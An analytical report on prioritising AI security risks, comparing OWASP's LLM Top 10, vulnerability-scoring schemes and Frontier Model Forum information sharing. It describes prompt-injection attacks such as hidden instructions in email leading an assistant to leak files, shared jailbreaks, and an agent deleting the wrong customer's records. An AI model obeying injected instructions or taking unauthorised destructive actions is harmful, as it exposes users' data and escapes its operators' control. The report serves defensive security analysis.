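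The choice of databases matters at least as much. PyPI's *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is an open dataset that maps incidents to OWASP's categories. Its documentation doesn't identify it as the record behind the 2026 list, but the dataset shows the choices that anyone compiling such a record has to make. It counts research demonstrations and disclosed vulnerabilities as incidents, along with real attacks. It also includes an entry for every probe in garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, so its count for a risk could rise just because garak added more tests. It leaves out cases of bias or unfairness unless they also involve a security failure such as stolen data. Two careful people using different rules could easily produce different top tens.

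People close to OWASP's list say defenders don't have prompt injection under control. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the community once compared it to SQL injection, an attack on databases that programmers can largely prevent with enough care. He said the comparison had proved false, and that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June.

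These remarks don't refute the defence effect. A team can accept that its model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions and restrict what the model can reach, as OWASP advises. If an attack then fools the model, nothing important happens and nobody reports it. But this claim is narrower than OWASP's, and it applies only to organisations that have imposed such limits.

Data leaks are harder to reconcile with OWASP's explanation. Companies have spent heavily for decades to prevent them, yet disclosure seems to rank about as high on incidents as in the vote. If strong defences keep prompt injection out of the incident record, they should keep leaks out too. One good answer, which concerns reporting rather than defences, is that the law often requires companies to report a leak of personal data, whereas few laws require them to report that someone manipulated a chatbot.

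The explanations make different predictions, so researchers could test them. If strong defences are the cause, company logs should show many blocked attempts, and similar attacks should succeed far more often where defences are weak. If under-reporting is the cause, confidential surveys and insurance claims should reveal many more successes than the public databases do. To check how the classifiers sorted the records, people could label a random sample by hand without seeing the classifiers' answers. Repeating the count with one database at a time would show how much the result depends on the choice of databases. These last two checks need only the records that OWASP has already gathered, so they would be easy to do first. For now, under-reporting looks at least as likely an explanation as strong defences, and both may contribute.

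Accepting the defence effect without some test of this kind would be a mistake, because people could use the same reasoning to keep any risk they favour high on the list. If they take a low count to mean that defenders are working hard and a high count to mean that the danger is great, no count could ever move a risk down.

Even if OWASP is right, readers have to decide how they will use the ranking. Suppose that defences have reduced a company's yearly losses from prompt injection from 100 to 10, while misinformation costs it 40 a year and nobody is working on it. The prompt injection defences belong at the top of a list of defences to keep, because abandoning them would cost 90 a year, but a new engineer may do more good working on misinformation. OWASP's order makes most sense for someone designing a new application, who has no defences yet and should consider the full loss of 100.

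### Is misinformation a security risk?

OWASP defines misinformation as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. In 2023 the corresponding category was overreliance. The newer name shifts the emphasis from users who trust a model too much to the output itself.

This kind of failure can be a security problem even though it needs no attacker. Under NIST's definitions, someone can trigger a vulnerability by accident, and anything that actually endangers the integrity of information is an incident. An agent that misreads a policy and deletes the wrong customer's records does the same damage as an intruder who deletes them on purpose. Attackers can also exploit predictable mistakes. If a coding assistant keeps recommending a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can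 publish malicious code under that name for developers to install.

Most false answers don't do this. Invicti describes a hypothetical assistant that reports a critical flaw where there is none, so an on-call engineer spends three hours looking for it. That harm is real, but a confused colleague could have caused it too, and the main way to prevent it is to make the assistant more accurate. A student who hands in an essay full of invented references has also been harmed by misinformation, but a security team couldn't have prevented it.

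The ranking depends heavily on whether such cases are counted. Misinformation is presumably rare in vulnerability databases and common in a database of harms. Suppose it makes up 1% of 5,000 entries from the former and half of 1,600 from the latter. That gives 850 cases, or 13% of the total. If the harm database had been half the size, misinformation would have made up only 8%, even if it were just as common in reality.

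Invicti sees the gap between the vote and the incidents as a warning that teams still judge misinformation by how people used to use language models, when a wrong answer went no further than the chat window. That may be part of the reason, but the voters are mostly people who work on security, and they may also have ranked misinformation near the bottom because they consider it someone else's job. Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote shows what practitioners worry about and focus on, while the incidents show what has caused harm. If he's right, the gap doesn't necessarily mean that either measure is wrong, and averaging the two mixes a ranking of security concerns with a ranking of harm in general.

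Misinformation also overlaps with excessive agency. Respan describes excessive agency as covering damaging actions that follow from unexpected or manipulated output, whatever made the model misbehave, so an agent that acts on its own false conclusion fits both categories. A security list would probably do better to count those cases under excessive agency, because a limit on what an agent may do works regardless of why the agent went wrong. Misinformation could then cover only security decisions that people make on false advice, such as when an analyst ignores an intrusion after a false all-clear from the model. Whoever is responsible for quality could handle ordinary mistakes. With those boundaries, misinformation might well lose its high place in the ranking by incidents, and excessive agency might rise further.

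### The lists for agents and for websites

OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, separate from its LLM list, on 9 December 2025. It covers risks such as goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The agentic list applies when the model is an actor that uses tools, remembers earlier sessions and causes effects elsewhere, rather than a component of an application. Many real incidents could fit either list, and Respan reports that OWASP advises people to read both.

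Excessive agency climbed three places on the original list even though the risks of autonomous agents now have their own list. Voters may have paid little attention to the division between the lists, or ordinary applications may now give their models so much power that the division means little. The rankings don't show a company with a single security budget how the third risk on one list compares with the first on the other. The company may also count the same problem twice, because prompt injection is one of the ways an attacker can hijack an agent's goals.

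OWASP's older list for web applications, by contrast, relies mainly on data and uses a survey of practitioners to fill a few places. The 2025 edition draws on contributed data covering more than 2.8 million applications. Its top entry is broken access control, which means failing to stop users from doing things they aren't permitted to do.

When testers examine a known set of applications, analysts can work out what share had a given flaw, which matters more than the size of the dataset. OWASP's 6,639 AI incidents don't come from a known set of applications, so analysts can't tell whether a category is large because its failures are common or because people report them more readily. Testing also finds flaws before attackers use them, so the data includes flaws even if they never cause an incident or the company never reports one. But testers find only what they know how to look for. A survey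 can fill some of that gap by adding risks that practitioners have noticed but tools can't yet detect.

OWASP could collect similar figures for AI. If testers ran the same set of prompt injections against several thousand working applications, the share of applications that failed would measure how exposed organisations are, without relying on anyone to report an attack. Comparing applications with and without particular defences would also give direct evidence about the defence effect. OWASP already publishes an AI Testing Guide with methods for this. Some categories would be much harder to cover. Testers can try prompt injection through an ordinary conversation, but to look for supply-chain weaknesses or poisoning they need access to the systems that build and store the model. Even then, tests can miss a backdoor until one happens to include its trigger.

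## What makes one AI flaw more urgent than another?

A team that accepts OWASP's ranking of risk categories still has to decide which individual flaws to fix first. It could start with the flaws that would do the most damage, the ones attackers are most likely to exploit, or the ones they already exploit. It could also consider how the damage would affect its own business. Security specialists have built separate schemes around these criteria, and the schemes often lead to different priorities for the same flaw.

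### Severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains it. In version 4.0, an analyst starts with eleven Base questions. Five are about the attack: where the attacker can launch it from, whether they must evade built-in protections, whether it works only under particular conditions, what access they need beforehand, and whether another user has to do anything. The other six are about damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, with three for the flawed system and the same three for any systems beyond it.

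The answers can combine in 104,976 ways, too many for experts to score one at a time. Debian's *CVSS::v4*, the calculation written as code, instead places each combination at a level on six scales. The top level of one scale, for example, is for attacks that anyone can launch over the internet without a login or any help from a user. Combinations with the same six levels form a group, and there are 270 groups. FIRST (2023) had experts compare these groups, and each now has a fixed score. If a flaw is milder than the worst in its group, the code subtracts a little from that score, then rounds to one decimal place.

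The Base answers alone can place a flaw in only 36 of the 270 groups. To place it in any of the others, someone has to answer the Threat question, about whether attackers have used the flaw or have working code for it, or the Environmental questions, about a particular organisation's needs and protections. If the analyst leaves these blank, the calculation assumes that attackers already use the flaw and that the organisation badly needs whatever the flaw damages. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, says that only the organisations running the software can supply these answers. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes only Base assessments, so a flaw that nobody has attacked can have the same public score as one that criminals use every day. Rapid7 warns against using the Base score alone to assess risk.

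### Likelihood and evidence of attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, according to the security company Hive Pro (2023). Its statistical model uses records of past attacks and facts about the flaw, such as its age, its vendor and whether anyone has published code to exploit it. FIRST updates the estimates daily.

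Probabilities are useful because people can do arithmetic with them. If a company has 200 flaws, each with a 1% chance that attackers somewhere will use it within the month, it should expect them to use about two. If the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers use at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. CVSS scores don't allow such calculations. But EPSS leaves out how much damage an attack would do, and it estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw against anyone, which is much higher than the chance that they will use it against one particular company.

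EPSS also covers only flaws with a CVE identifier, so it has no estimate for a prompt injection that works on a company's privately built chatbot. It may be less reliable for the AI flaws it does cover, because much of the evidence of past attacks comes from sensors that detect traces of known exploits. A malicious sentence in an email can look like any other sentence, so these sensors may miss it.

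CISA's KEV catalogue relies on evidence of past attacks instead of a forecast. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE identifier, if there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and if users can do something about it, such as install an update. A listing is stronger evidence than a forecast, but it comes only after somebody has been attacked and noticed. It also doesn't show how many organisations attackers have hit. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's assistant wouldn't have qualified, because there was no known attack on customers and they had nothing to install.

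### From a score to a decision

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) helps an organisation decide when to act on a flaw. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software makers handle newly found flaws. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* gives the example of a developer whose product includes a flawed library but never uses the flawed part. The developer has little reason to hurry, but the library's maker probably wants a fix as soon as possible, so a single score for the flaw can't suit them both.

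CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* sets out a decision tree for organisations that run other people's software. They answer four questions:

- Is there no known exploit, a public demonstration, or evidence of real attacks?
- Is the system's exposure to attackers small, controlled or open?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack?
- Is the impact on people's safety and the organisation's mission low, medium, high or very high?

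The outcome is Defer, Scheduled (fix it during regular maintenance), Out-of-Cycle (fix it at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary) or Immediate (put everything into fixing it, even if normal work has to stop). Only three of the 72 possible combinations of answers lead to Immediate, and all three require real attacks on an openly reachable system. Another 20 lead to Out-of-Cycle, 42 to Scheduled and seven to Defer.

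The tree is easy to explain to a manager, but a company may find most of its flaws in the Scheduled pile, with no indication of which to fix first. The tree also ignores the cost of a repair. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes the agency's own version, which has five questions and different outcomes: Track, Track*, Attend and Act.

### Adjusting for AI agents

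The same flaw can do more damage in an AI agent than in ordinary software. In OWASP's example, an autonomous agent with the same database flaw as a passive reporting tool might read the database, interpret what it finds and email it to a competitor. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to measure this difference. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March.

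The formula has two steps:

Uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*B* + Uplift) × *M*

*B* is the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score. *F* is the sum of ten factors describing the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory, each of which an analyst rates 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 if the agent's protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if partial and 0.67 if strong. The uplift fills part of the gap between *B* and 10.

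OWASP scored ten example flaws without allowing for any protections. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with one rated Low, three Medium, three High and three Critical. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP advises treating scores within the same band as equivalent, so a company with these ten flaws would have seven tied as the most urgent.

Much of this bunching comes from the formula. If an agent's factors add up to 9 and working demonstrations exist, a flaw that scores 2.0 on CVSS ends up at 9.0 and one that scores 9.0 ends up at 9.9, so both are rated Critical. If the factors add up to 6.5, even a harmless flaw, with a CVSS score of zero, would get 6.3. Presumably nobody would score such a flaw, but a large part of each result evidently reflects the agent rather than the flaw.

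This makes AIVSS more useful for deciding whether to restrict an agent than for deciding which of its flaws to fix first. OWASP draws a similar conclusion for cases where the uplift exceeds the original score. In one of its examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an assistant's goals, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP recommends limiting such an agent's autonomy, tools and memory rather than focusing on the underlying flaw.

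The values for protections also have odd effects. Since *M* is 0.67 for strong protections, a flaw with strong protections can't score above 6.7, which is Medium. With partial protections, the maximum is 8.3, so the flaw can't be Critical. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to revise it as organisations report how well their protections work. In an example from *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026), a flaw's score rises from 6.0 to 7.2 despite partial protections.

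MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, labels techniques by the evidence that they work. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in research, Demonstrated if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and Realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Users can now filter the catalogue by these labels to help them prioritise emerging and mature threats (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026).

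A defender with little time might reasonably start with the Realized techniques, but a technique needs only one incident to get that label, which doesn't show how often the attack happens or how much damage it does. The labels also apply to techniques, not to the individual flaws that defenders have to fix. For example, attackers have hidden instructions for AI assistants in real phishing emails, which justifies calling that technique Realized, but that doesn't mean they have used the particular flaw in EchoLeak.

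NIST's Cyber AI Profile ranks security work rather than individual flaws. Its preliminary draft, from December 2025, takes the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as having an inventory of systems, and gives each one a High, Moderate or Foundational priority. It does this separately for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A company could use it to decide whether to improve its inventory or its monitoring first, but not to decide how urgently to fix a flaw in its email assistant.

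### Scoring the email assistant

Suppose a company's email assistant has a flaw like EchoLeak, but none of the filters that EchoLeak had to get past. The assistant can read an employee's email and files but can't change them or run code. A researcher has published a working exploit, but nobody has reported a real attack.

An analyst using CVSS 4.0 might answer the Base questions like this:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
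|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Network | Anyone can send an email |
| Must the attacker evade protections? | Low complexity | There are no filters |
| Does it need special conditions? | None | The usual set-up is enough |
| What access does the attacker need? | None | The sender needs no account |
| Must a user do something? | Passive | The employee asks an ordinary question |
| Damage to confidentiality | High | The attacker can get the employee's files |
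| Damage to integrity and availability | None | The attacker can't change files or stop the service |
| Damage to other systems | None | The analyst counts the assistant and its files as one system |

CVSS rates the flaw on six scales. Ease of access is at the middle level because the attack needs a user. Simplicity is at the top level, damage to the assistant is in the middle and damage elsewhere is at the bottom. The scales for attacks so far and for the organisation's needs are at the top by default. Flaws with the same six levels share a fixed score, which is reduced slightly here because the flaw does no damage to integrity or availability. The result is 7.1, which is in the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

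For AIVSS, the analyst also has to rate the agent:

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.5 | It retrieves files without asking but takes no critical actions |
| Tools | 0 | It can only read |
| Natural language | 0.5 | Language directs searches and answers, not other actions |
| Context | 1 | It draws on all the employee's email and files |
| Unpredictability | 1 | Its answers vary, with weak safeguards |
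| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show only part of what it did |
| Memory | 0.5 | It remembers only the current session |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always acts for the same employee |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its instructions or code |

The factors add up to 4. With a published demonstration, *T* is 0.97, so the uplift is (10 − 7.1) × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.13. There are no protections, so *M* is 1 and the final score is 8.2, which is also High.

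For SSVC, the analyst answers that a public demonstration exists, that exposure is open because anyone can write to the mailbox, and that attackers can automate the attack. In an ordinary company, the leak might be embarrassing and expensive but wouldn't stop any essential work, so the impact is low and the tree gives Scheduled. In a law firm, the leak might bankrupt several clients and prevent the firm from representing others for some time, so the impact is high and the tree gives Out-of-Cycle.

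The schemes also respond differently once attackers start using the flaw:

| Scheme | Company, no attacks | Law firm, no attacks | Company, real attacks | Law firm, real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS Base | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| AIVSS | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| SSVC | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
| KEV | Not listed | Not listed | Can be listed | Can be listed |

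The CVSS Base score stays the same because the Base questions cover neither the organisation nor the attackers' behaviour. The company could lower its score by recording that it has little need to keep these files secret, or that nobody has attacked yet, but someone there would have to do this for every flaw. The AIVSS score also depends on the agent's powers, so it would rise if the same assistant could send money or change its own code, even without counting any effect of the extra damage on the CVSS score. SSVC is the only scheme in the table that distinguishes the law firm from the company.

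AIVSS and SSVC also give different weight to real attacks, which add only 0.1 to an AIVSS score but raise the SSVC priority by a whole level. OWASP argues that a published attack on an agent is nearly as bad as an attack in progress, because people can often copy it in plain language and other AI systems can turn it into a usable attack. This is plausible for prompt injection, but OWASP supports it with argument rather than measurement. If OWASP is right, SSVC gives too little weight to published attacks on agents, and if it's wrong, a company using AIVSS will rush to fix flaws that attackers ignore.

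CERT/CC has drafted a version of SSVC for agents, which could combine the two approaches. The draft, an unfinished page called *AIVSS*, replaces the questions about exposure and automation with one about whether the agent is a copilot, a specialist or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems. The email assistant is a copilot, so the draft tree gives the same results as before: Scheduled if the harm is contained and Out-of-Cycle if the leak threatens the whole organisation. A prime mover that could do equally serious harm would get Immediate, even if nobody had yet shown how to attack it.

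### When analysts disagree

Another competent analyst could score the email assistant differently. If they decided that asking an ordinary question doesn't count as user interaction, the CVSS score would rise from 7.1 to 8.7. If they counted the file store as a separate system, they would have to record damage there too, and the score would rise again. Two similar choices could explain the whole gap between Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak and the NVD's 7.5. In CVSS 3.1, the earlier version, a remote flaw that needs no login or user action scores 7.5 if it only exposes all of one system's data. It scores 9.3 if the analyst adds that the damage reaches another system and that the attacker can alter a little data.

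The CVSS equation contributes much less error than analysts' disagreement about the answers they put into it. NIST (2022) tested whether the CVSS 3 equation reflects the opinions of the experts who maintain the system. Its scores differed from the experts' consensus by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. A better equation would therefore do little to make scores consistent while analysts still disagree about the answers.

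*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some CVSS questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. When 59 of them scored the same flaws again, 68% gave severity ratings that differed from their own earlier ones. Most participants knew about these problems and still considered CVSS useful. The study covered only conventional flaws, scored with version 3.1. Version 4.0 has clearer questions about damage to other systems, but analysts of AI flaws also have to decide where an assistant ends and its data begins, so their scores may well be no more consistent.

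AIVSS has more places for analysts to disagree. If a second analyst rated six of the email assistant's ten factors half a point higher, the score would rise from 8.2 to 9.1 and become Critical. Analysts could also disagree about how to score the assistant if the company installed a filter that stopped only some attacks. One might call the filter a partial protection, which would lower the score to 6.8, or Medium. Another might point to the published attack that gets past it, call it ineffective and leave the score at 8.2. A third might count the filter twice, by lowering the CVSS score because attackers now have to evade it and then applying the partial-protection reduction as well.

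SSVC has fewer questions, but each answer matters more. An analyst could argue that exposure is controlled instead of open, or that attackers can't reliably automate the attack because they have to wait for the employee to ask a suitable question. Either judgement would lower the law firm's priority from Out-of-Cycle to Scheduled.

The schemes would rank flaws differently even if every analyst gave identical answers. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski et al., 2025) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months, and found large disparities in how the four ranked the same flaws. Some disparity is expected, since a severe flaw may be hard to exploit and an easily exploited one may do little harm. The disparities are a problem mainly for companies that choose one scheme and assume it covers everything.

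### When a rough scale misleads

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, damage on the other and a priority in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such a grid can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose a company rates flaws using two thresholds, a likelihood of 50% a year and damage of $500,000. A flaw below both thresholds is Low, and a flaw above only one is Medium. One flaw has a 40% chance of causing a $350,000 loss, so it is Low, with an expected loss of $140,000. Another has a 10% chance of causing a $650,000 loss, so it is Medium, with an expected loss of $65,000. The company would fix the Medium flaw first, even though the Low flaw's expected loss is more than twice as large.

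Cox found that this kind of mistake is worst when frequent problems tend to be mild and severe ones rare. A risk matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. AI security may fit this pattern, since people often manipulate chatbots, usually with little harm, while the theft of a model's weights is rare and could be ruinous.

Any scheme that sorts flaws into a few bands can have similar problems at the boundaries between them. OWASP advises treating scores of 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical, but acting on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 because one is Medium and the other High. By that rule, a 7.0 is equivalent to an 8.9 but not to a 6.9. An important change at 7.0 would justify the rule, but OWASP took the thresholds from CVSS so that the two systems would match.

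Defenders of rough scales can reply that Cox's comparison requires figures most companies don't have. If the 40% in the example is a guess somewhere between 5% and 60%, the expected loss is anywhere from $17,500 to $210,000, and multiplying the figures doesn't settle which flaw to fix first. Without a rough scale, companies often fix whichever flaw arrived first or whichever worries the most senior person. A scale with written definitions at least lets two teams see which answer they disagree on.

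This reply is convincing for sorting the clearly urgent from the clearly trivial, but it doesn't justify using a scale to separate close cases or reporting scores to decimal places. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* shows that an analyst can turn the CVSS answers into a rating such as High without calculating a number. CERT/CC prefers this because people often misuse the numbers and set poor priorities as a result. A company that has good figures for its own losses should use them instead of a matrix, which would only discard information.

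Organisations can also use the same scale but set different priorities. CERT/CC encourages teams to keep the definitions of its questions fixed but lets them choose the priority that follows from each set of answers. Two teams can then agree on every fact about a flaw, but one schedules the repair while the other, which tolerates less risk, does it at once. One trusted body can establish some of the answers for everybody, such as whether attackers have started using a flaw or whether someone has shown how to automate the attack. Each organisation still has to work out how exposed its own systems are and how much an attack would hurt it.

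## What do AI developers agree to tell one another?

A company often can't judge how urgent a flaw is without information from others, such as whether attackers have used it elsewhere. When attackers target the most advanced AI models (frontier models), the developers are often the first to find out. In March 2025, the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell one another some of what they learn. The agreement doesn't rank dangers, but its scope still sets priorities, because only dangers within that scope reach specialists at six rival companies through the agreement's confidential channel.

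### How the agreement came about

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with four members: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders wanted trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI safety, but the first agreement took 20 months. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the firms' experts and lawyers spent a year defining what they could share and arranging legal protections. The Forum also tried smaller exchanges, helping to notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's threat intelligence reports.

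All the members signed. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

| Kind | The Forum's examples | An invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, data poisoning, inputs designed to make a model misbehave | A prompt that defeats one developer's safeguards also works on a rival's model |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack | Someone uses stolen passwords to look for a model's weights |
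| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyberattacks, a model's ability to act on its own | In testing, a new model corrects mistakes in a plan to grow a dangerous virus |

The agreement lets recipients use the information for only nine purposes, all related to safety and security, such as testing their own models or improving the filters that block attacks. This rule would be hard to enforce, because a warning about a model's capabilities could influence a rival's research plans without leaving any trace.

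### What the scope leaves out

The Forum limits information sharing to dangers "unique to frontier AI". It focuses on serious risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

Much of OWASP's list falls outside these limits. An assistant with too many permissions can delete a company's records whether it runs on a frontier model or an older one. Ordinary data leaks, false answers and runaway computing bills aren't unique to frontier models either. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's email assistant is a borderline case. The hidden instruction was an input designed to make a model misbehave, but leaking one company's files isn't a danger to the public on the scale the Forum has in mind.

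The same applies to software flaws that AI finds. A model's ability to find thousands of them is a capability of concern, but a flaw in a payroll program isn't unique to frontier AI, even if only a frontier model could have found it. The agreement therefore gives developers a reason to warn one another about the model, but leaves fixing the payroll program to other bodies.

The Frontier Model Forum defends the narrow scope in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). It argues that a well-defined set of risks brings together the teams working on them and gives those teams information they can use. Broader sharing, it says, could overwhelm them with reports that don't concern them, and other channels already handle more general problems.

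This argument works well for a bioweapon jailbreak, because few people can assess one and no one should wait for one to appear in an incident record. But the agreement's scope also suits its members commercially. Exchanging such a jailbreak does them little harm, whereas figures on how often their assistants leak customers' files could reduce their sales. The agreement doesn't cover those figures, although they would help the companies that buy the assistants.

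### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum reported in a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology or computer security. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to circulate tools too sensitive to publish.

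In the May brief, the Forum separates information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Suppose a developer's testers find a jailbreak that gets a model to give instructions for making a toxin. Telling other developers before anyone misuses it is information sharing. If a malicious user then gets the instructions, the law may require the developer to notify an authority, which is incident reporting. Blocking the user, repairing the safeguard and finding out what else the user obtained are incident response.

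The Forum wants companies to share near misses, such as the testers' discovery, mainly through voluntary channels. It warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. It also argues that vague reporting rules would produce many reports of little value, and that regulators may lack the staff to act on the reports they receive.

These warnings are plausible, but they come from an organisation whose members would have to do the reporting. If six companies know about near misses and the regulator knows about none, the regulator can't tell whether the industry is getting safer. One compromise would be to keep individual reports confidential but send the regulator regular totals. The regulator could also promise not to use a voluntary report as grounds for a penalty, while still penalising a company that hid an actual incident.

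Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that policymakers should improve existing channels instead of building new ones (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow companies to share, and on when the government might have to disclose sensitive information that companies give it voluntarily.

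### Cooperation against copying

The best-documented cooperation through the Forum concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often do this legitimately, but Meserole uses "adversarial distillation" for industrial-scale copying that breaks the provider's terms of service. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published information about such campaigns, and the Forum released a brief on the subject the same day as Anthropic. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three firms were sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts.

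Firms can detect suspicious activity more easily when they pool what they see. Suppose three developers each investigate any group of linked accounts that sends them more than 100,000 unusual queries a week. Someone who sends 70,000 to each would avoid investigation, despite sending 210,000 in total. The firms could compare account details, network addresses and hashed prompts. A hash is a kind of digital fingerprint, so two firms can check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

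The cooperation apparently went no further than detection. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Meserole as saying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. Each firm can block suspicious accounts on its own, but if they all agreed to refuse the same customer, a court might treat that as a boycott.

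The security case for working on distillation is that a copied model acquires many of the original's abilities but not necessarily its safeguards. If the copier releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the original developer's monitoring. Meserole told Congress that US developers' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. He didn't separate the effect of distillation from that of foreign developers' own research, which would also narrow the gap.

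Distillation is a real security problem, but it also costs the members money, since a cheaper copy competes with the original. This shared commercial interest probably made cooperation easier, and it makes distillation a poor test of how much members would share about a danger that threatens only the public.

The firms have also cooperated outside the Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only of models they had already released. In September 2026, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three also plan their own standards body, without government oversight.

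### What outsiders can't check

The Frontier Model Forum calls its first year of sharing promising and credits it with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It hasn't published figures that would let outsiders test that claim. Its *Publications* page lists the announcement, the update and the brief, but no count of the items members shared.

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six firms contribute, or whether two share most of the information while the others benefit without contributing. They also can't tell how quickly a firm repairs its safeguards after a warning, or whether it would have found the problem without the warning.

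The Forum could publish much of this without helping attackers. For example, an attacker would learn almost nothing useful from an announcement that members had shared 60 jailbreaks in a year, that five of the six firms had contributed and that the median repair took nine days (all invented figures). An independent auditor could check the numbers and test a sample of the jailbreaks to see whether they still worked. Without this kind of evidence, the Forum's account shows that members use the channel, but not how much safer it has made anyone.

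### What the law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, bans agreements in restraint of trade. As Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. Sharing jailbreaks would probably fall under the rule of reason and be found lawful. Jointly deciding to delay new models is much riskier, because it restricts output.

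Companies may avoid the risk of an antitrust case even if they would probably win, because fighting one is expensive and losing can mean paying three times the damage. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which made the law less predictable. Firms can ask officials about a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, and by then attackers may have found the jailbreak the firms wanted to discuss.

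Congress dealt with a similar problem in ordinary cybersecurity. In 2014 the two agencies declared that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, but companies still had doubts. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 therefore created an explicit antitrust exemption for private organisations that exchange signs of cyberattacks, and defences against them, for cybersecurity purposes. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), the Act also protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing.

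The Act probably covers some of the information shared under the Forum's agreement, such as the network addresses of people trying to steal a model's weights. It is much harder to argue that the Act covers a warning that a new model can help someone design a biological virus, because the warning doesn't describe a threat to a computer system. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between developers, but recommends that Congress make this explicit. Just Security concludes that the Act doesn't cover current AI risks.

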